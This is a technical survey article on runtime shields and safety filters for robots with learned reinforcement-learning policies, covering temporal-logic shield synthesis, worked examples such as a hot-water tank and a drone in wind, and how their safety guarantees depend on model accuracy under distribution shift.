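# Runtime shields for learned robot policies and their safety guarantees under distribution shift

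## What a runtime shield is and what its guarantee says

A runtime shield is a safety component for robots controlled by a learned policy, which is a machine-learned function (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot observes to an action. The shield checks each action the policy proposes against a stated safety rule before it reaches the motors. If the action passes, the shield lets it through; if it fails, the shield blocks or replaces it. Each replacement is called an override. The check needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and any proof about the shield depends on the accuracy of that model.

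Roboticists have long put safety layers of this kind even around controllers that perform well. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) attributes this practice to unpredictable surroundings, imperfect sensors, and small errors that add up.

### Why penalties are not enough

Most research on shields concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates it with a delivery drone on a grid. The state is the drone's cell, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind can push the drone off course, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state. For example, a drone that flies north from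 cell 4A reaches 4B with probability p and 5B, which contains a building, with probability 1 − p. After each step, the learner receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. The aim of training is a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Attaching a large negative reward to every crash does not guarantee that a learned policy is safe. During training, the learner has to try actions to find out what they do, so it crashes before it learns to avoid crashing. After training, the best policy under this reward may still take risks. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100 points and a shortcut carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of crashing. The expected penalty is 0.1 points, so the best policy takes the shortcut if it saves more than that. A larger penalty raises this break-even point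 but does not remove it, and a trained network only approximates the best policy.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block. Each time the car hit a wall, it received a penalty and the simulation restarted. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In a grid world, they also trained a learner with very large penalties, and it never earned as much reward as the others.

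A designer may leave a hazard out of the reward, and even a policy trained on the right reward can fail in states unlike those it encountered in training (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Constrained reinforcement learning sets a separate limit on safety costs, but the limit usually applies to their expected total. A policy can therefore stay within the limit and still suffer a rare catastrophe on a single run (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*).

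### Rules that a shield can enforce

The rule that a shield enforces is called its specification. It states precisely, in a form that a program can check, which runs of the robot are acceptable, where a run is the whole sequence of states and actions. Engineers usually write the specification as a set of forbidden states or in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, a drone's specification might be "The drone never enters a cell that contains a building."

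It is also a safety property, which means a requirement that something bad never happens. Technically, every run that violates the property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A requirement to achieve something by a deadline can also be a safety property. For example, "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is one because a violation can be detected when the thirtieth minute ends.

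Without a deadline, the rule becomes "the drone eventually reaches its target", which is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. No finite stretch of flight can show that it never will. Such a property is awkward to enforce because whenever a shield steps in to force progress, the policy might have made that progress by itself a moment later. A shield can, however, keep the goal possible, for instance by stopping the drone from draining its battery on the way. Most shields therefore enforce only safety properties, many of which a robot can satisfy by standing still forever, and leave the policy to complete the task.

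### Before the policy or after it

An action is safe only if the robot can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the modelled surroundings do. An acceptable next state is not enough, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The states from which the robot can always avoid the forbidden ones form the winning region, which engineers compute by solving a safety game. A shield keeps the robot inside this region and should interfere as little as possible.

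Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the policy, called a preemptive shield or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. In software, the list is a mask that marks each action "yes" or "no". The program sets the probability of every "no" action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a current tool that supplies such a mask at every step of training.

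This arrangement has the advantage of leaving the choice among safe actions to the learner. But the learning algorithm has to accept a mask. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, and adding a mask to the others can be hard. The shield also has to work out the whole set of safe actions, which takes much more computation than checking a single proposal. This is easy with four compass directions but can be difficult with continuous motor commands. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a learner cannot learn properly if it is offered only the few actions the shield has time to verify.

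A shield placed after the policy (a post-posed shield, or post-shield) checks each action the policy proposes. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The replacement may be a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, a random safe action, or the safe action closest to the one proposed. The main practical advantage is that a post-shield works with an already trained policy, without retraining the network or giving it information about the shield.

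During training, though, overrides complicate learning because the policy proposes one action but the reward comes from the action the robot performs instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but cannot rule them out of the final policy. Giving them the substitute's reward may make them part of an optimal policy, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training for the guarantee to hold, even if the robot seems to have learned to act safely.

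*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can also cause trouble at deployment. The robot can oscillate at the edge of the safe region as the policy repeatedly pushes it outward and the shield pushes it back.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the performance of these approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All of them kept the system safe. Simply replacing unsafe actions performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and penalizing each override improved the results further, but two small control problems are weak evidence for a general ranking. Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not reduce long-run performance if it is perfect, meaning that it overrides an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. Under such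 a shield, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, and an optimal policy trained with the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

The comparison there is with the best *safe* policy, so a robot that has to avoid a risky shortcut still loses time by taking the longer route. Perfect shields are also rare. Oh and colleagues used neural approximations in their own experiments with a simulated car. One version simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting an action and recorded no violations in any training run. Another relied on a learned safety score and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unshielded baselines had.

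### A conditional guarantee

The guarantee of a shield has the form "if … then". It rests on an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that is meant to include every behaviour relevant to safety. For a shield that tolerates no risk at all, it runs as follows:

The specification holds on every run, whatever the policy proposes, provided that the environment behaves only in ways the abstraction allows, the shield receives the true values of the state features it uses, and the robot starts inside the winning region.

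The proof is by induction. The robot starts in the winning region. By definition, every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the robot there for every response the abstraction allows, and the shield permits only such actions. So the robot is still in the region after one step, and the same argument applies to each later step. No state in the region breaks the rule, so the robot never breaks it.

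None of the premises concern the policy, so the argument holds whether the policy is well trained, badly trained or completely random. This makes shields attractive for neural networks, which are often too large to analyse directly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore need not repeat the safety verification each time they change the main controller. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision from the aircraft's predicted path, without needing information about why the pilot was not responding. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

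The proof assumes that the shield's model is correct, so the guarantee may not hold if the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's shield assumes that the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. At 2 metres per second, the robot would need 1 metre to stop, so the shield lets it come within 1 metre of a wall before braking. On a wet floor, the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, and the robot needs 2 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the shield has worked as designed.

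The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues has the same limit. They show that the robot can break the specification only after the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. When they compute the winning region, they count every such departure as a win for the robot, because an environment that could do anything could always force a crash, and no action would be safe. The proof therefore guarantees nothing once the environment has departed from the abstraction.

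The guarantee also depends on correct sensing. A shield can ensure that the robot never reaches a state marked "collision", but, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera software mistakes a person for a shadow, the shield will approve actions that are safe around a shadow, even if they endanger the person.

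Krasowski and colleagues require the model to over-approximate the real system, which means that it must allow everything the real system can do and may allow more. Each extra behaviour in the model is one more that the shield must guard against, so the winning region shrinks and overrides become more frequent. If the model allows too much, no safe action remains and no shield can be computed unless someone relaxes the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, since whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment. Their argument seems right. With a shield, someone has to verify the model instead of the network, but the model is usually much smaller and easier to inspect.

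Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a robot works and the conditions its developers used to train the policy, or to model and calibrate the shield. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, give as examples rare situations that were absent from the training data and objects whose shape or colour looks different in operation. If a shift affects only the policy, the guarantee still holds, because the shield overrides the additional bad actions that the policy proposes. If the environment behaves in ways the abstraction does not include, the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that the abstraction covers the environment's behaviour. In the drone example, suppose the model includes a southwest wind. If that wind blows twice as often as expected, a shield that works with probabilities would be affected,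 but one built for the worst case would not, because it already allows for a gust at every step. A north wind would break the assumption, because it produces moves that the model does not contain.

### Where the word comes from

The first shields were designed for hardware too complex to verify, not for robots. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. However complex the controller, a small circuit attached to its output can ensure that the two roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The paper already proposed that engineers could certify only the shield.

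A traffic-light shield sets the lights itself, so it can enforce these rules without a model of the road. A robot's shield controls only the motor commands, and whether a command leads to a collision depends on physics and on other people. Alshiekh and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, therefore had to add the abstraction when they brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2017 (conference version 2018), which made the guarantee conditional on that abstraction. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method in 2018, using a theorem prover.

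Control engineers had already been building similar systems under other names. "Safety filter" is their usual term for a component that checks and modifies a controller's commands. "Runtime assurance" is broader and covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller, which is a simple trusted controller that takes over when the main one cannot be shown safe. Hobbs and colleagues list other names, including sandboxing and emergency braking, and treat shielding as runtime assurance applied to reinforcement learning. These terms are still used loosely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) places safety filters under runtime assurance, alongside the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller takes over from a high-performance one. It also says that its own Simplex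 system "shields" a learned controller.

Oh and colleagues make a stricter distinction: shields come from finite abstractions, while safety filters work on the original system, which is often continuous. Many authors don't follow this distinction ("model predictive shielding", for example, is a method for continuous motion), but it reflects a real mathematical difference. A computer can calculate the winning region of a finite model exactly. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the least restrictive shield is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so designers have to settle for simpler dynamics or a shield that blocks more than it must.

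## Building a shield from a temporal-logic rule

A program can compute a shield from a written rule when the model of the robot's surroundings, called the abstraction, is finite. In the standard procedure, given by Alshiekh and colleagues, an engineer writes the rule in temporal logic and supplies the abstraction. The program turns the rule into an automaton, combines the automaton with the abstraction to form a game, and finds the states from which the robot can stay safe. The resulting shield permits only actions that keep the robot in those states. Their running example is a hot-water tank, which is small enough to solve by hand.

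The tank holds 100 litres, and the controller opens and closes an inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whatever the controller does. The rule is that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that is unknown in advance. The policy has to learn to run the tank with the least energy, and the shield has to keep it within the rule while it learns.

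### Writing the rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps, in this case one per second, and adds operators for time to ordinary logic. X p means that p holds at the next step, G p that it holds now and at every later step, and F p that it holds now or at some later step. The formula p U q means that p holds until q does. The tank's rule is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
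∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first line requires the level to stay between its limits. The second requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that, for a total of three seconds. The third sets the same requirement for opening. The formula is a safety property and does not use F or U, which can express a wait with no deadline.

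The shield enforces the formula as written, including any mistakes. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule, meant only as a simplified illustration, for a robot that moves along a line and should never go below position 0. The formula requires that if the position is less than 1, the step must not be less than −1. But from position 0.5, a step of −0.9 satisfies the formula and takes the robot to −0.4. A synthesis program would accept this formula and produce a shield that provably enforces it but still lets the robot go below 0.

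### From the rule to a game

The program translates the formula into a safety automaton, which is a finite set of memory states with transitions between them. At each step the automaton reads the robot's action and a label describing its surroundings. A run satisfies the rule if the automaton never enters its error state. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, for example, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton only needs to count consecutive steps there. For the tank, it must store the valve's setting (open or closed) and how many more seconds the valve must keep it (two, one or none), which gives six combinations.

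The abstraction is also an automaton, and it reads the same actions and labels. It enters its error state when something happens that the model rules out. In whole litres, the tank's level can stay the same or fall by 1 each second while the valve is closed, and stay the same or rise by 1 or 2 while the valve is open. To qualify as an abstraction, the automaton must never reach its error state on any run of the real system. It needs no probabilities, and it can leave out the heater because the rule does not depend on energy use.

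Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the robot and its environment. In each turn the environment picks an observation, the robot picks an action, and both automata move. Let Q be the states of the rule's automaton and F those among them that are not errors, and let Q′ and F′ be the same sets for the abstraction. The robot wins if the game always stays inside the set

(F × Q′) ∪ (Q × (Q′ \ F′)).

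The robot wins if, at every step, either the rule is intact or the environment has behaved in a way the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the lost states into one error state, and all the states in which the model has failed into one "paradise" state, from which the robot always wins. The resulting game has 602 states, about what one would expect from six valve conditions and roughly a hundred water levels, plus the two merged states.

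### Solving the game backwards

The program finds the winning region by working backwards from a list of the unsafe states, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. In each round, it adds every state where, for each action the robot could take, some response by the environment leads to a state already on the list. It stops when a round adds nothing, and the unlisted states form the winning region.

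For the tank, counted in whole litres, this takes two rounds. Levels 0 and 100 are unsafe. The first round adds the states in which the valve cannot change yet and one bad second can cause a failure: closed at 1 litre, or open at 98 or 99. The second round adds the states that can lead to those a second later: closed at 2 litres with two seconds left to wait, or open at 96 or 97 with two seconds left. A third round adds nothing, because a valve that is free to change can always be set to avoid failure. Opening it stops the level from falling, since at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out, and closing it stops the level from rising.

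| Valve | Seconds it must still keep its setting | Levels from which the robot can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2 | 1–2 litres |
| Closed | 1 | 1 litre |
| Open | 2 | 96–99 litres |
| Open | 1 | 98–99 litres |
| Either | 0 | none |

Only nine of the roughly 600 combinations are losing. The shield permits an action if the next state is certain to be in the winning region. This rule produces the two thresholds that Alshiekh and colleagues report. If the policy opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach 95, 97 and then 99, when the valve may close again. From 94 litres it can reach 96, 98 and then 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.

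If the valve closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 3, 2 and then 1 before the valve can open again. If it closes at 3, the tank can run dry. The shield therefore opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

The shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres because, in the model, 1 litre may flow out every second, although the level would stay the same if no water flowed out. Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second. In their tests, all learners found the best way to run the tank, but those with the shield found it much sooner.

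### What the construction proves

The correctness proof applies the induction described earlier to the states of the game. It assumes that the environment is an MDP and that the abstraction covers all its runs.

The paradise state can cause a shield to permit unsafe actions. Suppose the tank leaks, and the level falls from 50 litres to 48 in one second with the valve closed. The model allows a fall of at most 1 litre, so the game moves to paradise, where the robot has won and every action counts as safe. A shield that follows the definitions exactly will then permit any action, including leaving the valve closed while the tank drains.

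The impossible reading at least proves that the model is wrong, and an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm or a backup controller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends that probabilistic shields have a fallback, such as braking or landing, for when the robot is outside the winning region. Worst-case shields seem to need one just as much.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it has to. If the shield forbids an action, the environment can force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction allows. The shield cannot rule out an environment in which every move the abstraction allows has positive probability, because such an environment fits everything observed so far. A violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, so the forced violation has positive probability in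 that environment, whatever the policy does later. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee the rule there.

Whether a shield is minimal therefore depends on the abstraction. If the tank's real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, since the level could reach only 98.5 in three seconds. The shield would still forbid it, because its model assumes the inflow can reach 2 litres per second. An engineer who wants fewer overrides has to supply a tighter model, which real conditions are more likely to violate.

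Minimal interference also doesn't determine which safe action a post-shield should substitute for a forbidden one. In the basic construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank several actions so that the shield can take the first safe one. In a 15 × 9 grid world with a moving opponent, the only learner that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield overrode it.

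### Rules about numbers

Ordinary LTL works with true-or-false facts, so someone has to divide quantities such as water level into bands by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) allows the rule to contain arithmetic. In one example, the environment sets a whole number x at each step and the system responds with a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x in the same step. Suppose x is 5 and then 10. The second y must be above 9 and at most 10, so it must be 10. If the policy proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

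The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, which turns the rule into ordinary LTL. It then adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables are possible. For example, if x is at least 10, then y cannot be both at most 9 and greater than x. This formula prevents the solver from relying on combinations that no number satisfies. With it added, the original rule has a solution exactly when the true-or-false version does. The shield then converts the true-or-false solution back into a number, and it can choose the safe number closest to the policy's proposal.

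Rodríguez and colleagues prove this correct for any policy, provided that an algorithm can decide certain formulas of the arithmetic involved. They also describe a shield that needs less computation because it is built from a single winning strategy rather than the whole winning region. It is just as safe but overrides some harmless actions, because it treats any departure from its strategy as dangerous. On 13 test rules, their shields took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to compute a final output, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues.

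Kim and colleagues applied the approach to a robot that navigates without a map, using laser measurements of its distance to nearby obstacles. Without a shield, the trained policy reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%, and the collision rate never settled at zero during training. Many shields for continuous motion can reach a situation where no action satisfies all the rules at once, so their method checks before deployment that a safe action exists for every possible observation.

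Their shield also enforces a rule with memory, which keeps the robot from going in circles by stopping it from returning to the same region within a set number of steps. Rules that refer to earlier numbers can make the check undecidable, so it may never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the current state and action fully determine the next values of the quantities in the rule. They report that the shield kept the robot safe with little effect on its success rate. But the requirement rules out random disturbances that affect those quantities, such as wind or slipping wheels.

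### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but in danger at high speed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) starts from this example. If the model's states contain only positions, an engineer has to add speed and acceleration by hand before a shield can limit them. The paper's method derives such quantities from the sequence of recent positions. With one position per second, the speed is s₍t₎ − s₍t−1₎, the acceleration is s₍t₎ − 2s₍t−1₎ + s₍t−2₎, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) uses the last four positions.

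A rule of order k depends on the last k + 1 positions. The program can treat each such sequence as one state of a larger game and solve that game in the usual way. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only k positions, because the model supplies the candidates for the next one, and they prove that fewer may not be enough. In their counterexample, the environment reveals a yes-or-no signal, and the robot passes through a corridor of identical cells and must repeat the signal at the end. A shield whose memory is one step too short no longer has the signal stored by then.

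In simulations by Cano and colleagues, a car heads for a wall or an obstacle and can brake or steer. As the shield accounts for higher orders, the car avoids high speeds and sharp turns and takes longer to finish. The shield checks positions on a grid at fixed time steps, and the researchers leave open how it affects the underlying continuous motion.

### Rules that demand progress

A warehouse robot should not drop a parcel, but it should also eventually deliver it. This second requirement is a liveness property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the policy will eventually try every permitted action, the shield only has to keep the goal reachable. For other policies, the shield has to force some actions, which raises the timing problem mentioned earlier.

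Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, deal with this by gradually increasing the pressure on the policy. Their STAR shields (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields) are post-shields for policies that assign a probability to each action. They can enforce any ω-regular rule, which includes every safety and liveness rule that LTL can express. The program solves a game and stores the result as a strategy template, which places three kinds of requirement on the robot's actions. The robot must never take an "unsafe" action, must eventually stop taking "co-live" actions, and must keep taking actions from each "live group" for as long as it keeps returning to the states where they are available. Any behaviour that follows a winning template satisfies the rule.

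At each step the shield adjusts the probability μ(a) that the policy gives to action a:

- If a is unsafe, its new weight is 0.
- If a is co-live, its weight is μ(a) − γ × (the number of times the robot has taken a).
- If a belongs to a live group, its weight is μ(a) + γ × (the number of visits to the group's states since the robot last took one of the group's actions).

Other actions keep their weight. The shield rescales the weights to sum to one, removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales the rest. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure grows, and an operator can change it while the robot is running.

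Suppose a cleaning robot often passes its charger, and its policy turns in to charge with probability 0.1 and drives on with probability 0.9. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After ten passes without charging, turning in has a weight of 1.1 and driving on still has a weight of 0.9, so the robot turns in with probability 0.55. After 170 passes without charging, the probability of driving on falls to 0.9/18, or 0.05. The threshold θ then removes that option, and the robot has to charge.

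Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded run that starts in the winning region satisfies the rule, either with certainty or with probability one, depending on which kind of template the program computed. They also prove that a suitable choice of γ and θ keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded policy's. For discounted reward, the robot must be able to satisfy the rule from every state. For average reward over an endless run, it must also be able to move back and forth between the places that give reward and the places the rule requires it to visit.

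The second result is less impressive than it sounds because, as the paper acknowledges, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability will satisfy the rule with probability one under these conditions, even without a shield. Such a policy may do so extremely rarely, however, and STAR shields add control over how often.

On 383 random grids, a higher γ made the robot visit the required region more often and earn less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far from the reward. A simpler method that added randomness to the policy could not raise visits above a very low level.

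The shield also improved results in a test where the proof did not apply. In LunarLander, a standard simulation of a spacecraft landing, the policy had learned to touch down safely but not to aim for the landing pad. The spacecraft's state has eight continuous dimensions, but Anand and colleagues built their shield from a 60 × 60 grid of positions and treated each action as moving the craft by one cell. This grid is not a valid abstraction of the craft's motion, so the shield came with no guarantee. In 200 runs, the craft landed on the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a shield that enforced only safety, and 87% with a STAR shield. This is good evidence that the method can steer a policy.

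The proof does apply in the two tests with finite models, and the template needs only the graph of possible moves, not their probabilities. A longer version of the paper, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), notes that other post-shields also assume access to the underlying MDP or do not guarantee correctness. For safety, the abstraction has to include everything the environment might do. Liveness makes it harder to build because it must also exclude routes to the goal that the real robot cannot take. Meeting both requirements remains an open problem. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related approach that repairs a rule's assumptions at runtime while preserving liveness.

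### How the computation grows

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, so the difficulty is that the graph can be very large. Each feature of the environment multiplies the number of states, so ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion states. The most effective remedy is to leave out features the rule does not depend on. For example, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that a shield for a delivery drone that must avoid buildings can ignore temperature and the choice of destination. It reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states but warns that real applications may need far more.

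Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for the grid worlds, the simulated car and the water tank in about two seconds or less each. Shields for liveness properties take longer to compute. Anand and colleagues needed up to about an hour for a simulated kitchen with two cooks, using graphs of 68,000 to 2.2 million states. The computation happens once, before deployment.

The rule can also be the bottleneck, because translating a safety formula into an automaton can produce a number of states that is doubly exponential in the formula's length (2 raised to a power that is itself exponential). *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) notes that no method can avoid this in the worst case. Symbolic representations, which describe large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, make the translation faster in practice without changing that limit, according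 to *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017). The worst case matters less for short rules like the tank's, whose automaton has only a few states.

Rules that depend on past positions also take a lot of computation. With |S| positions and |A| actions, Cano and colleagues' method takes time of order |S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A| for a rule of order k. On a road with 1,000 positions, a limit on jerk (k = 3) would mean checking a trillion sequences for each action. But most of these sequences are physically impossible. If the car can reach at most ten positions from any given position in one step, only about a million remain.

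Cano and colleagues save further work by enforcing the limits one at a time, starting with position and speed. The program discards any sequence that breaks a lower-order limit before considering the next limit. On a grid of about 470 × 120 cells, this removed nearly 90% of the candidates and cut the computation from 48 seconds to 19, while the basic method had not finished after a minute. On a slightly larger grid with looser limits, the early rounds removed nothing, and all three methods timed out.

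These figures all assume a finite set of states. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a bouncing ball. It divides the continuous states into cells and works out which cells each action can lead to. No algorithm can do this exactly for every such system, so the tool approximates the answer, and it decides whether a cell is safe by checking a finite number of points inside it. If a dangerous point lies between the ones it checks, the shield can let the real system fail even when the finite game is solved perfectly.

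## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

A worst-case shield treats unlikely events like likely ones, so it can leave the robot with no permitted action. On the drone grid in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind can carry the drone from cell 4A into the building at 5B whether it flies north or east, so 4A lies outside the winning region. If the drone's starting cell is also outside that region, no shield can guarantee a safe flight. Other aircraft and faulty parts cause similar problems. A drone cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that behaves erratically enough. Assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic, but a model that lets them fail at every step is too pessimistic to be useful.

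A probabilistic shield keeps such failures in the model but gives each a probability. It permits an action if the resulting chance of a violation is small enough. It therefore needs the transition probabilities of the MDP, which a worst-case shield does not use. Errors in these probabilities can invalidate its guarantee.

### Computing the smallest achievable risk

Even a tiny risk at each step makes failure nearly certain over unlimited time. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000. Designers therefore usually calculate the risk over only the next h steps, called the horizon, which may be the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives a second reason to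 limit the horizon: the model only approximates the real world, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

Let x(s, h) be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, if the robot always acts as safely as possible. Dynamic programming computes it from shorter horizons to longer ones:

```
x(s, h) = 1                                    if s is unsafe
x(s, 0) = 0                                    if s is not unsafe
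x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)    otherwise
```

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum itself is the risk of action a. The shield permits a if

```
Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1) ≤ ε
```

where ε is the threshold that the designer has chosen. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. If an exact answer takes too long, the program has to use an upper bound, since an underestimate could let a dangerous action through.

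Suppose that if the drone in cell 4A flies north, it has a 95% chance of reaching 4B and a 5% chance of hitting the building at 5B. With a horizon of one step, the risk is 0.05. With a longer horizon, the program also counts what may happen after 4B. If the smallest achievable risk from there is 0.02, flying north has a risk of 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.069. A threshold of 0.05 would forbid the move, and a threshold of 0.07 would permit it.

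### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold on a grid where a drone must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The researchers computed pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, then trained one learner with each shield and one without a shield.

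The unshielded learner chose the shortest route, a narrow passage with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it took the longest route, all the way around, and earned a lower final reward.

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The two shields that accepted some risk also led to faster learning and higher rewards than the zero-risk shield or no shield. The unshielded learner could have taken any of these routes, so its lower reward must come from crashes or incomplete learning. The experiment used a single small grid, and the thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 allowed the same passage, so the results give little guidance on choosing between them.

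### How permitted risks add up

The threshold test evaluates each step separately. In an example from the same article, the chance of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy is sure to meet this limit only if it chooses action B at most once. Suppose B fails with probability 0.1 and the alternative, A, never fails. B passes the test at the first step because the robot could choose A from then on. The calculation starts over at the second step, so B passes again. A policy that chooses B four times passes every test but fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

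The article considers two stricter rules. The shield could forbid B altogether, which works here but in other models can leave no permitted action. Or it could permit B only if the robot has not used it before. The article argues that shields with this kind of memory are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious, since they restrict a robot because of risks it has already survived. It therefore keeps the step-by-step test and acknowledges the flaw. In the drone demonstration, a threshold of 0.05 means that after each permitted action the drone could still keep its risk of crashing within 5% over the horizon if it flew as safely as possible from then on. This does not guarantee that at most 5% of flights crash.

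An action that passes the shield's test can also lead, by chance, to a state where no action passes. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the best choice fails half the time, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 0.05, so it passes a threshold of 0.05, but in the bad state every action has a risk of at least 0.5, so none passes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its threshold shield ignores past risk and that the agent may reach states where the guarantee does not hold.

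Jansen and colleagues avoid the dead end with a relative test. Their δ-shield permits an action if

```
δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)
```

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the robot always has something to do. But if the safest action has no risk at all, only risk-free actions pass, however small δ is (unless it is zero, which switches the shield off). If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, an action with a risk of 0.8 passes too. Risks still accumulate as well, and Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability.

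One test of the method used a simulated forklift truck in a warehouse with other vehicles. A run ended when the truck had delivered all its packages or collided. The shield looked 10 steps ahead and worked only at the crossings nearest the exit. During training, the truck delivered all its packages in 16% of runs without a shield and 71% with a shield at eight crossings. Extending the shield to more crossings had little further effect. The remaining collisions would still be unacceptable in a real warehouse.

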